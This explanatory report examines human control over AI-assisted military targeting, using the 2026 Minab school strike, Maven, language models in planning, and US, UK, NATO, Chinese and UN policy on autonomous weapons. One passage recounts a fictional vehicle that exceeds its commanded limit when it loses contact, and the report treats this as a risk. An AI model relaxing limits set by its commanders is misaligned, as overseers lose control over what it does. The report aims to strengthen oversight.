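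The US government had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to O'Connor. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In May, Cooper told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", but later that month said "I don't think it was us" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the elections of 3 November.

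A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission said that US forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site but did not verify it sufficiently. It also found that they had failed to confirm that the building was still a military objective, and called this reckless. US officials did not answer the mission's requests, so it had to judge what they knew without their account.

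Unnamed officials have told reporters more about how the mistake happened. According to Just Security's summary, the preliminary US inquiry found a targeting error caused by outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the target database. The building had looked like a school for years. Satellite images show that it gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and had a play area by 2017, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in March. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noted in 2019 that the building was a school, but did so in a software tool that was not connected to the target database.

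When DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with newer images from another agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the military had bypassed repeated warnings to verify old data again, and that this directly contributed to the strike.

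The sources disagree about how much the software was to blame. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, interviewees blamed the people who maintained and checked the data. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources listed over-reliance on AI, old images and staff cuts among the causes.

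These accounts are consistent if Maven took an old entry from the database and put it on a list of recommended targets. A person would then have made the original mistake, and the software would have spread it faster and made it look recently checked.

The companies have said little to settle the matter. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true even if Maven recommended the school, because software can work as designed when the record it uses is wrong. Anthropic makes Claude, a language model (a program that reads and writes text) that reportedly ran within Maven. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that he also said he did not know what part,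 if any, Claude had played in the strike.

David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, also believes that a human made the final decision. If so, that person was not an essential operator, because the Tomahawk cruise missile used in the strike guides itself. The person was there as a moral agent and failsafe, but probably lacked the information for either role. Semafor points out that reviewers who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Spending longer on a record marked "naval base" would not have helped them.

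The UN mission's finding about the commander raises a separate problem, because if the intelligence had been right, someone would have had to judge whether killing a senior commander inside a school justified the deaths of the children. That person would have needed to know that the building was a school. If CNN's sources are right, the people who bypassed the warnings had more influence over the outcome than whoever approved the strike.

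The case does not give an error rate for Maven, because the one known mistake among 13,000 targets leaves out any that nobody has investigated. Articles about Minab sometimes cite older Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, the data showed that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures measure how well software recognises objects in images, and better recognition would not have corrected an old database entry that nobody compared with an image.

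### What the remedies cost in speed

In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A force can make approval more than a formality, but most ways of doing so take time. Suppose ten reviewers are on duty around the clock and approve 1,000 targets a day by spending 14.4 minutes on each. The added times in this table are illustrative:

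| Remedy | Assumed cost | Approvals a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 |
| Recorded reasons | 3 minutes per target | 830 |
| A cap on approvals | At most 3 an hour for each reviewer | 720 |
| Hiding the machine's ranking at first | 6 minutes per target | 710 |
| Expiry dates on data | 30 minutes for each of the 30 per cent of records that have expired | 620 |
| A second source | 15 minutes per target | 490 |

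If the force adopts all of them, each target takes 47 minutes on average and the ten reviewers approve about 300 a day. The Iran campaign's average pace was close to that and would need 12 reviewers on duty. Approving 1,000 a day would take 33 on duty, or about 100 people in three shifts. That is five times the Army's team of 20, but a twentieth of the 2,000 people who did such work in 2003. If the force used a small part of the saved labour to check targets, it would keep much of the speed.

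Requiring a second source takes the most resources of the remedies and is the most likely to have prevented the strike on Minab. The source has to be independent of the database entry, such as a satellite image from this month that shows what the building is, rather than a report that repeats the entry.

Software could do a first check much faster. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the comparison flags eight of these and 5 per cent of the correct ones. Reviewers would then have about 58 targets to examine, which at half an hour each would take 29 of the day's 240 reviewer-hours. The force would catch eight errors using about an eighth of its reviewing time, but two would get through, and a reviewer might trust them more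 because they had passed the check. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

Analysts can renew records in peacetime, so expiry dates need not slow a force down on the day of an attack. With a one-year limit, the entry for the Minab site would have come up for review about eight times after the play area appeared. These reviews help only if renewal requires a new image. If an analyst can renew a record with one click, the software will show a recent date beside old information, which is worse than showing the old date. Peacetime renewal also needs staff, and The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy was not a high priority for DIA before the war.

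A cap on approvals removes the reward for rushing, but it cannot make officers think about each target. An officer could approve three targets in a minute and wait out the rest of the hour. Commanders will object that a cap does the most harm on the first day of a war, when aircraft, launchers and leaders are easiest to find. The force could exempt targets that are likely to move and keep the cap for buildings. In Iran, many strikes on buildings could probably have waited. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

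Written reasons are easy to require, but they easily turn into stock phrases, and an officer can now ask a language model to write them. A specific question is harder to answer without checking the evidence, such as "What is the building used for now, and what is the date of the image that shows it?" The answers also let an investigator see later what the approver knew. If most answers are identical, the approvals were probably a formality.

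Hiding the ranking addresses automation bias because the reviewer has to form a judgment before seeing the software's output. The force can then record how often the reviewer and the software disagree, and which was right. However, a reviewer who knows that software chose every site on the list has already received a recommendation. The force can weaken this hint by mixing in sites that the software rejected, so that being on the list no longer implies that a site is a target. If one in five sites on the list is a rejected one, reviewing takes a quarter more work. Hiding the ranking would not have helped in Minab, where the record itself was wrong.

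Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. Checking after a strike takes no time from the approver. It comes too late for the first victims, but analysts who find that one record was ten years old can suspend every other target with a record of that age before the next day's strikes. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

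### Language models and agents in planning

The US military began using language models for this work in the Iran war. Brennan describes Claude as an additional reasoning layer within Maven. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to press reports, the Pentagon was still using Claude after falling out with Anthropic over the company's terms of use. The Trump administration has also said that it used Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to enable strikes on Iran. It said this while defending Musk's data centre in a lawsuit, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

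Older software might show the approver a score of 87, which at least prompts them to ask what the number means. A language model can write a clear paragraph explaining why a site is a naval base, and the paragraph will read just as well if it omits that the information dates from 2015. It may also cite three reports that all copied the same database entry, making one source look like three. The approver therefore needs to see the origin and date of every important claim and be able to open the original source.

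Software agents go further by carrying out a series of tasks on their own. An agent could search several databases, choose the relevant records, estimate civilian harm, match a weapon to the target and hand an officer a finished file. The officer would then approve many small choices without knowing they had been made. A force can divide the work so that a person confirms what the target is before the agent chooses a weapon. At three minutes per target, this extra approval takes as much time as recording reasons does in the table, and it stops an early mistake from carrying through to the later steps. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon announced an initiative to use such agents, according to The Decoder.

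Much military planning involves no decision to kill, and the case for speed is stronger there. Brennan cites an Air Force general who said that AI had cut the time to get intelligence about threats to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Such warnings need much less checking than proposed targets, because an error may make a pilot turn away needlessly rather than kill a family. CSET sees similar gains in resupplying ammunition and in planning daily flights, which now takes 72 hours.

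Agents can also help the approver. An officer could have one agent assemble the case for a strike and another look for evidence against it, such as a school on a map, a recent photograph of children or an analyst's objection. The second search might take seconds and give the officer a short list to read. But CSET concludes that the main obstacle to such tools is access to data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets that only one unit holds. An agent looking for reasons not to strike the site in Minab could have found the analyst's 2019 note only if somebody had connected the agent to the tool that held the note.

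## Dividing the roles among designers, commanders and operators

Different people can fill the roles of operator, moral agent and failsafe, sometimes years apart, but each then depends on what the others pass on. In 2019, more than six years before the strike, an analyst noted that the building in Minab was a school. That was part of a failsafe's work, but it saved nobody, apparently because the note never reached the people who chose the targets.

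### Who can fill each role, and when

| Stage | Operator | Moral agent | Failsafe | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nobody yet; engineers decide which tasks will need a person | Officials decide which kinds of target the weapon may ever attack | Nobody yet; engineers build the abort command and the cut-off | The conditions the design assumes, and its known weaknesses |
| Testing | Trial crews, who show whether a person improves accuracy | Officers and lawyers who can rule out some uses | Testers who find faults and can withhold approval | Error rates, the test conditions and any faults still present |
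| Mission planning | Planners who supply coordinates | The commander who weighs the target against civilian harm | Analysts who check the target against recent evidence | The purpose, the limits, the age of the evidence and what would cancel the attack |
| Launch | The crew who bring the weapon into range or lock it on | Whoever releases it, if they know enough to refuse | The same person, if they can see what has changed | The mode, the time of launch and when permission expires |
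| Supervision | The pilot, if the weapon needs steering | A supervisor with a live picture and enough time | The supervisor, and anyone else who can call a halt | Anything unexpected, including near misses |
| Review | Nobody | Commanders and investigators who judge whether the attack was right | Analysts who suspend other attacks that may share the same fault | Faults to the designers, and bad records to the planners |

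During design and testing, people mostly prepare roles that others will perform. For example, an engineer can design a way for the crew to stop an attack that takes place ten years later.

The operator role can move to an earlier stage without anyone noticing. A GPS-guided bomb steers itself to the coordinates a planner has entered, so it hits the right building only if those coordinates are right. That planner is now the essential operator, so a force should train and test planners as carefully as it once trained weapons officers.

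Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the US Army, describe two routines that armies already use for handing over a task. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and what the commander wants to achieve. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry it out and what could go wrong. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio instead of briefing each other in person, and an American A-10 attacked US Marines by mistake. People who receive a target from a database get no briefing, so they have to look up how old the information is and who last checked it.

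### Limits on the weapon, the place and the people

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly studied how to divide control in practice. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the resulting report, recommend combining three kinds of control:

- Limits on the weapon restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect. They can also make it shut down if it malfunctions or leaves its area.
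- Limits on the surroundings keep civilians away, for example with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone at sea.
- Supervision lets people watch the weapon and intervene.

Engineers build in the target types, planners set the area and hours of operation, and people on site maintain the barriers and keep watch.

An example shows why a force would want all three. Suppose a drone attacks every truck of a certain shape that enters its search area, and civilian trucks of that shape enter each 100 square kilometres once every five hours on average. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours will attack an average of 0.4 civilian trucks per mission. Halving both the area and the time cuts this to 0.1. Adding a supervisor who stops four out of five wrong attacks cuts it to 0.02. If the enemy jams the supervisor's link to the drone, the average rises only to 0.1, because the limits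 on area and time don't depend on the link. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want stricter limits on the weapon wherever jamming is likely.

They think weapons that attack people will probably always need supervision or direct human control, because a person may surrender or be wounded at any moment. They also argue that decisions at earlier stages cannot replace control at the time of use, when somebody has to judge the particular attack.

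Adding people can strengthen control or weaken it. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of wrong targets. Three equally careful reviewers who work independently would together miss fewer than 1 per cent. But if each relies on the other two and catches only 30 per cent, the three together would miss 34 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one careful reviewer.

Clear and separate jobs make this less likely. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

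people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. A drone with one camera needs three people, and four such drones need nine. The formula is a poor guide to swarms. If each of the 183 real robots in DARPA's largest swarm had carried one payload, the formula would have required 367 people, yet one commander directed them all with a small support team. Dividing the work is still sound, because somebody watching a target can easily overlook a failing machine or a bus coming down the road.

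### Control already spread through the planning

Some researchers think the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on the person who launches them, because people make most of the important decisions before launch. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a diagram from the UN's disarmament research institute, shows these decisions as an iceberg with the weapon at its visible tip. Below the surface, strategic commanders turn a political aim into military objectives, operational commanders turn these into tasks, and tactical commanders assign units and weapons.

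Ekelhof earlier illustrated this with an ordinary air strike on a military compound, at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Before taking off, the pilot receives the coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and the recommended bombs. Near the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release them, and GPS guides them down. The pilot never sees the compound and can't tell afterwards what the bombs hit. This strike would satisfy a rule that required human control only at the moment of release, even though the pilot had made almost no judgements about it.

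Ekelhof's example shows where humans exercise control, but not whether that control works. In May 1999, a month after the F-15E crew spared the church in Serbia, an American aircraft dropped GPS-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. According to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process did not catch the mistake. Planners had also sent the F-15E crew to the wrong place, but that crew had a camera and could steer. Even when control is spread through the planning, someone near the end of the process needs to be able to check that the target is what the planners think it is.

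Planners also depend on the weapon staying within the limits they set, so a two-tier account of human control covers the weapon's design as well as the planning. Two of its conditions come from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The weapon must respond to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and why others may blame them for what it does. On this account, even a weapon that selects its own targets can be under human control if planners confine it to a mission and designers meet both conditions. The account is least convincing for ground robots, which are likely to meet situations that no planner foresaw.

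### Certifying the weapon in advance

Cummings, whose missile experiment Sharkey cites, also wrote the article about the embassy and draws a different lesson from it. A former Navy fighter pilot, Cummings doubts that anyone can exercise meaningful control in a cockpit while stressed and overloaded with information, and instead proposes two layers of "meaningful human certification". In the first, a senior official certifies that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions. In the second, the manufacturer and the armed forces certify that the weapon can find and attack that kind of target better than people can.

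Cummings thinks the Tomahawk missile already passes this test for buildings and bridges at mapped positions. In 2019 no weapon that relied on machine learning to recognise moving targets came close to passing it. Image-recognition software that identified an upright school bus could fail when the bus lay on its side, as vehicles often do on a battlefield. Cummings believes armed forces would have a duty to use such a weapon if it ever proved better than soldiers.

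The case for certification draws on disasters in which people fully controlled the decision to fire. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Better recognition software might have prevented this, as might a short conversation between two controllers on the same American radar plane. The one talking to the fighters did not know that the other had cleared the helicopters to enter the area.

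Certifying a weapon does not prevent its use against a badly chosen target. The Tomahawk used at Minab was the kind of weapon that Cummings considers good enough, and greater accuracy would not have helped the children. Target approval would therefore need standards as strict as those for the weapon, including an expiry date for each approval.

Technology and Society also acknowledges that nobody yet knew how to certify such systems, because engineers could not predict when the software would misidentify something. Frequent changes make certification harder. If testing takes six months and the enemy changes its camouflage every two months, the results will be out of date before the weapon reaches the troops. A force could retest only what has changed, but it would have to show that the change affects nothing else.

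Certification can replace the operator, since it compares the weapon's accuracy with a person's. It can also settle some moral questions early, within the limits of any early judgement. A weapon with a low certified error rate will need stopping less often, but it still needs a failsafe, because no test before the war can show that a family has just moved into the target building.

Cummings would also end American arms manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. That would give them a reason to report weaknesses before a sale, but it could also lead them to write the conditions of use so narrowly that almost any accident would count as the crew's fault.

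### Commanding a machine like a subordinate unit

Many armies say they practise "mission command", in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the method to them. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat autonomous machines similarly, an approach they call "meaningful human command". They argue that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and removes the speed that made the machine attractive.

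Their version lets the machine interpret the commander's wishes. Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, meant something more like the directive a patient writes before losing the ability to decide. The commander would specify in advance what the system may do in various situations.

Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, revising an assessment that Bunker published in 2020:

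| What mission command requires | Can a machine do it? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding of the task | Partly | Yes, as a working model of the mission |
| Acting on what the commander wants to achieve | Partly | Yes |
| Following orders that leave the method open | Partly | Yes |
| Using initiative without exceeding the limits | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
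| Accepting risk | Yes | Yes |

The four changes from "partly" to "yes" are based on recent progress in AI and on a fictional story in which the machine performs well. A story can illustrate the idea, but it is not evidence that a real machine would behave that way. The "yes" for shared understanding is especially doubtful, because the same authors write that nobody has measured or even defined a machine's understanding in this setting.

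In the story, a commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report any route change that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey, with a recommendation. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without waiting. When the message arrives, the commander approves.

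On an hour's journey, the vehicle exceeded its time limit by 72 seconds, as a sensible human driver would have done. But the same behaviour could endanger civilians if the vehicle carried a gun and relaxed its limit on how close to a village it could fire. Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as a failsafe action, but a weapon that relaxes its own limits when it loses contact is closer to what Scharre calls "fail deadly". A commander should therefore specify which limits the machine may relax, such as arrival times, and which it may never relax, such as those that protect civilians.

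The order was also ambiguous. It required only a notification, but the story later treats 5 per cent as the limit of the vehicle's authority. Before it leaves, the vehicle gives a back briefing that confirms the mission, the route and the main constraints. A better briefing would also have covered what the vehicle would do if the detour added 7 per cent and it could not reach the commander. A force could test the software on hundreds of such cases in simulation, more than anyone could reasonably put to a lieutenant, and show the commander where its answers differ from what they want.

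Mission command depends heavily on mutual trust, the one principle that machines fail to meet in both assessments. A lieutenant who exceeds an order knows that they may have to justify it and could lose their career. A commander who gives a machine the same freedom keeps all the responsibility, because nobody can punish the machine. This is a reason to give a machine less freedom than a lieutenant of equal skill. Soldiers may instead give it more if they come to see it as a comrade. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows a platoon sergeant everywhere because of a software quirk. The platoon could easily mistake this behavior for loyalty.

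Under this model, the machine takes over the operator's work, and the commander acts as a moral agent before the mission starts. The failsafe role is the least reliable because it depends on the machine being able to report, and the model is meant for places where the machine often can't. Hepworth and colleagues also foresee machines that divide a mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. The commander may then not know which machine to stop.

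### Who answers when everyone held a part

One government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the Black Hawk shootdown. When so many people play a part in an accident, each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without the others.

Hepworth and colleagues would hold the military unit, both people and machines, accountable as a whole. This makes sense for correcting mistakes, since a unit can retrain its crews, change its procedures and compensate victims. But a court can't imprison a unit, and members who expect the unit to take the blame have less reason to check their own work.

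A force could instead ask each person to answer for one statement they could check. The designer certifies that the weapon turns back when it loses its communications link. The tester certifies an error rate under stated conditions, and the analyst certifies what the building was used for on a given date. The commander certifies that the attack is worth the expected harm. If the strike goes wrong, investigators can ask which statement was false and whether the person who certified it had enough time and information to know that.

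Signed statements would not have helped the Black Hawks unless someone had also been responsible for telling the fighter pilots about the helicopters. Each handover in the table therefore also needs someone responsible for it. The sender should have to confirm that the right person received the information, and the commander who brings the parts together should be accountable for any that are missing.

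### Machines that direct people

All these designs assume that a person is in charge. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect machines to direct the people in many teams. They argue that software has become good at planning, calculating and setting priorities, while robots still struggle with stairs, mud and unfamiliar objects, so it is often easier to replace the person who gives the orders than the person who carries them out. In Amazon's warehouses, software already assigns workers items to fetch and shows them where to find them. In war, people might haul and load a gun while a computer chooses its targets and aims it. Ukraine had reportedly taken steps towards this by 2022.

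A machine can come to command soldiers without anyone appointing it commander. When a headset marks a figure as a threat, the mark is only advice. But if that advice is usually right, a soldier who ignores it puts the whole squad at risk, so over time it can acquire the force of an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this is already true of C-RAM, which Scharre uses as a model of the centaur, because its operators are unlikely to contradict it.

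They find the prospect of machines directing soldiers troubling, since a machine could send people to their deaths without being able to value their lives. They concede that human commanders also use soldiers as means to an end, and that machine direction might save lives by preventing friendly fire. But they point out that anyone who objects to a machine risking its own side's soldiers will struggle to explain why a machine may choose which enemies to kill. Soldiers also seem to dislike machine direction. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines.

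In *AI* (Scharre and Sparrow, 2023), a US Army War College podcast, Scharre replied that the minotaur was a good concern to raise. He did not claim that people will stay in charge because they perform better, and he accepted that in chess the human now just gets in the way. He would let machines take over tasks where only accuracy and reliability matter, and asked which other tasks people should keep even if machines could do them. He also mentioned Kasparov's newer idea of the human as a "shepherd" who chooses the right AI system for each job. He left open what a country should do if keeping people in charge made it lose.

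An article in Military Strategy Magazine is more sceptical that machines will soon direct commanders. It cites experiments at the War College to question whether language models are suitable for operational and strategic planning. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could act as a general, but not that one could assign targets to a gun crew, which takes much less strategic judgement.

Sparrow and Henschke add that the same team can look like a minotaur or a centaur depending on where one draws its boundary. Software directs the gun crew, but an officer may have set which targets the software can assign. The role each person keeps therefore depends on their place in the team.

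The operator role is the best preserved, because somebody must move and load the gun before it can fire. But a crew 15 kilometres from the target sees only the gun. They could refuse to load it, but they have no information that would give them a reason to. The moral agent therefore has to be either the officer who sets the software's limits or someone who can see the target.

Infantry directed by software could be better failsafes than a supervisor with eight seconds to veto a missile, even though the supervisor is nominally in charge of the machine and the soldiers are not. If software sends a squad to attack a house 200 metres away, the soldiers need more than three minutes to walk there, and they may see children at the window before they arrive. In an interview about their article, Sparrow and Henschke say that soldiers under machine direction would need special training, as would the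 people who decide to use such systems. That training should teach soldiers that they may halt an attack because of what they see, without first proving the software wrong. Soldiers also need to be able to reach a human officer who can cancel the machine's orders, including orders that would get the squad killed needlessly.

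## Checking the roles against law and policy

The law of war puts duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. It does not require a person to trigger the weapon, and it mostly leaves open how much of the work people may give to a machine. National policies and the UN talks add demands for human judgement or control, but they rarely distinguish between the human's roles as operator, moral agent and failsafe. An assessor therefore has to work out which role each rule protects, and may find that a weapon meets most of the rules even though nobody can stop it after launch.

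### What the law of war asks of people

The main duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions:

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other two rules.

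The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties as customary law, which binds all states.

The moral agent is responsible for verifying a target and weighing the harm, and the failsafe is responsible for calling off an attack. None of the duties requires an essential operator. The duty to call off an attack has a weakness, because it applies only once somebody learns that something is wrong. A commander who fires a weapon with no camera or data link will learn nothing before it hits. A lawyer could answer that the commander should have chosen a weapon with a link if that was feasible. It may not be feasible under heavy jamming, and the law sets no numerical limit on the risk of error in that case.

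Article 36 of the protocol also requires states to review new weapons to determine whether international law would forbid their use in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own reviews, and few publish the results. If a weapon is lawful only because a supervisor will stop its mistakes, the review must also check whether the supervisor has enough time to stop them.

### US Directive 3000.09

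The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Scharre led the working group that drafted the first version. The directive sorts weapons into three categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This includes homing missiles that find the chosen target after launch.
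- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first category to a person in the loop and the second to a person on the loop. The match is loose because an operator who picks a tank and fires a homing missile at it has chosen the target but may be unable to reverse that choice.

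US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that, with every category of weapon it covers, the people in command and at the controls can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the UN described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. Just Security points out that the standard does not require constant control. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, so the directive doesn't require a person in the loop.

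The directive has a category for weapons that select targets without an operator, which it would not need if it required an operator in the loop. A Pentagon official, however, claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The stricter control is a senior review. Before development starts, and again before troops receive the weapon, three top officials must approve it, among them the Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need. Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

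- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers.

The directive therefore requires senior review for a drone that hunts for tanks, but not for a ship's gun in automatic mode. This makes sense because the incoming attack largely determines how fast the gun must fire, and civilians are rarely nearby. The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, but Just Security infers from it that US forces are not currently authorised to deploy them for attack. Just Security also notes that the Pentagon has never directly stated that it doesn't deploy them.

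It also has little to do with software that proposes targets. In Minab, the missile flew to a place that people had approved, so the weapon's autonomy was not at issue. An officer could approve a thousand targets from a list in a day without using any weapon that needs senior review.

### The 2026 revision and the Senate's bill

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision, or what a new version would change, so it is worth checking that the 2023 categories are still in force before relying on them.

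Just Security called for the revision to define "specific target group". The directive's examples are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but no rule limits how broad a group can be. If "any armoured vehicle in this valley" counted, a drone could hunt for tanks and still be classed as semi-autonomous, so no senior official would have to review it. Changing a few words could therefore remove more oversight than openly repealing the review requirement.

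Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Wanting reliability gives a force reason to avoid weapons that miss or malfunction, but no reason to keep a moral agent if the weapon hits what its commanders want. Horowitz still wants Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about force.

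The Senate's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the yearly law that sets US military policy, would partly achieve this. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to use it to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would also have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it, soon after Trump's order. The clauses will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

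The bill's clause on planning would cover decision-support systems, which the directive largely does not. But the bill uses the directive's phrase without defining it, so a 20-second approval might be enough to comply. A requirement that the approver see the date and source of the evidence would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check whether the screen shows them.

### Britain, NATO and China

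*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from the British Ministry of Defence, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement may be live supervision or setting the weapon's limits in advance. A British commander could therefore meet the policy in much the same way as an American commander could meet the US one, by exercising judgment before launch. The British policy sounds firmer because it calls some weapons unacceptable.

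NATO's principles for military AI date from 2021 and leave weapons decisions to member states. One principle, governability, calls for people to be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is close to Scharre's failsafe role. The principles do not specify how fast a person must be able to act, so an off switch that takes a minute to reach might meet the governability principle.

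China described two classes of weapon in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper suggests that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, in which case a ban on such weapons would cover almost none that an army would want to buy. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time. Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than anything in the US directive. A missile that no one can recall would fail it, and so would most artillery shells if the paper applied to them.

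These written positions don't show how any of the forces behave. Russia, which uses drones widely in Ukraine, agrees that people must control autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting. A state could support that position and still divide work between people and machines in almost any way.

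### The wording reached at the United Nations

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members act by consensus, so one government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted "elements of an instrument", which states could later turn into a treaty or a voluntary code.

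The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States were to ensure this through several measures:

- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
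- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

The first two measures provide for a moral agent, mostly before launch. The fourth would provide for a failsafe, but the words "and/or" allow a self-destruct mechanism to replace the person. If a munition starts attacking the wrong vehicles after ten minutes and destroys itself after an hour, the mechanism limits the fault to 50 minutes, but it cannot prevent an attack on a bus during that time.

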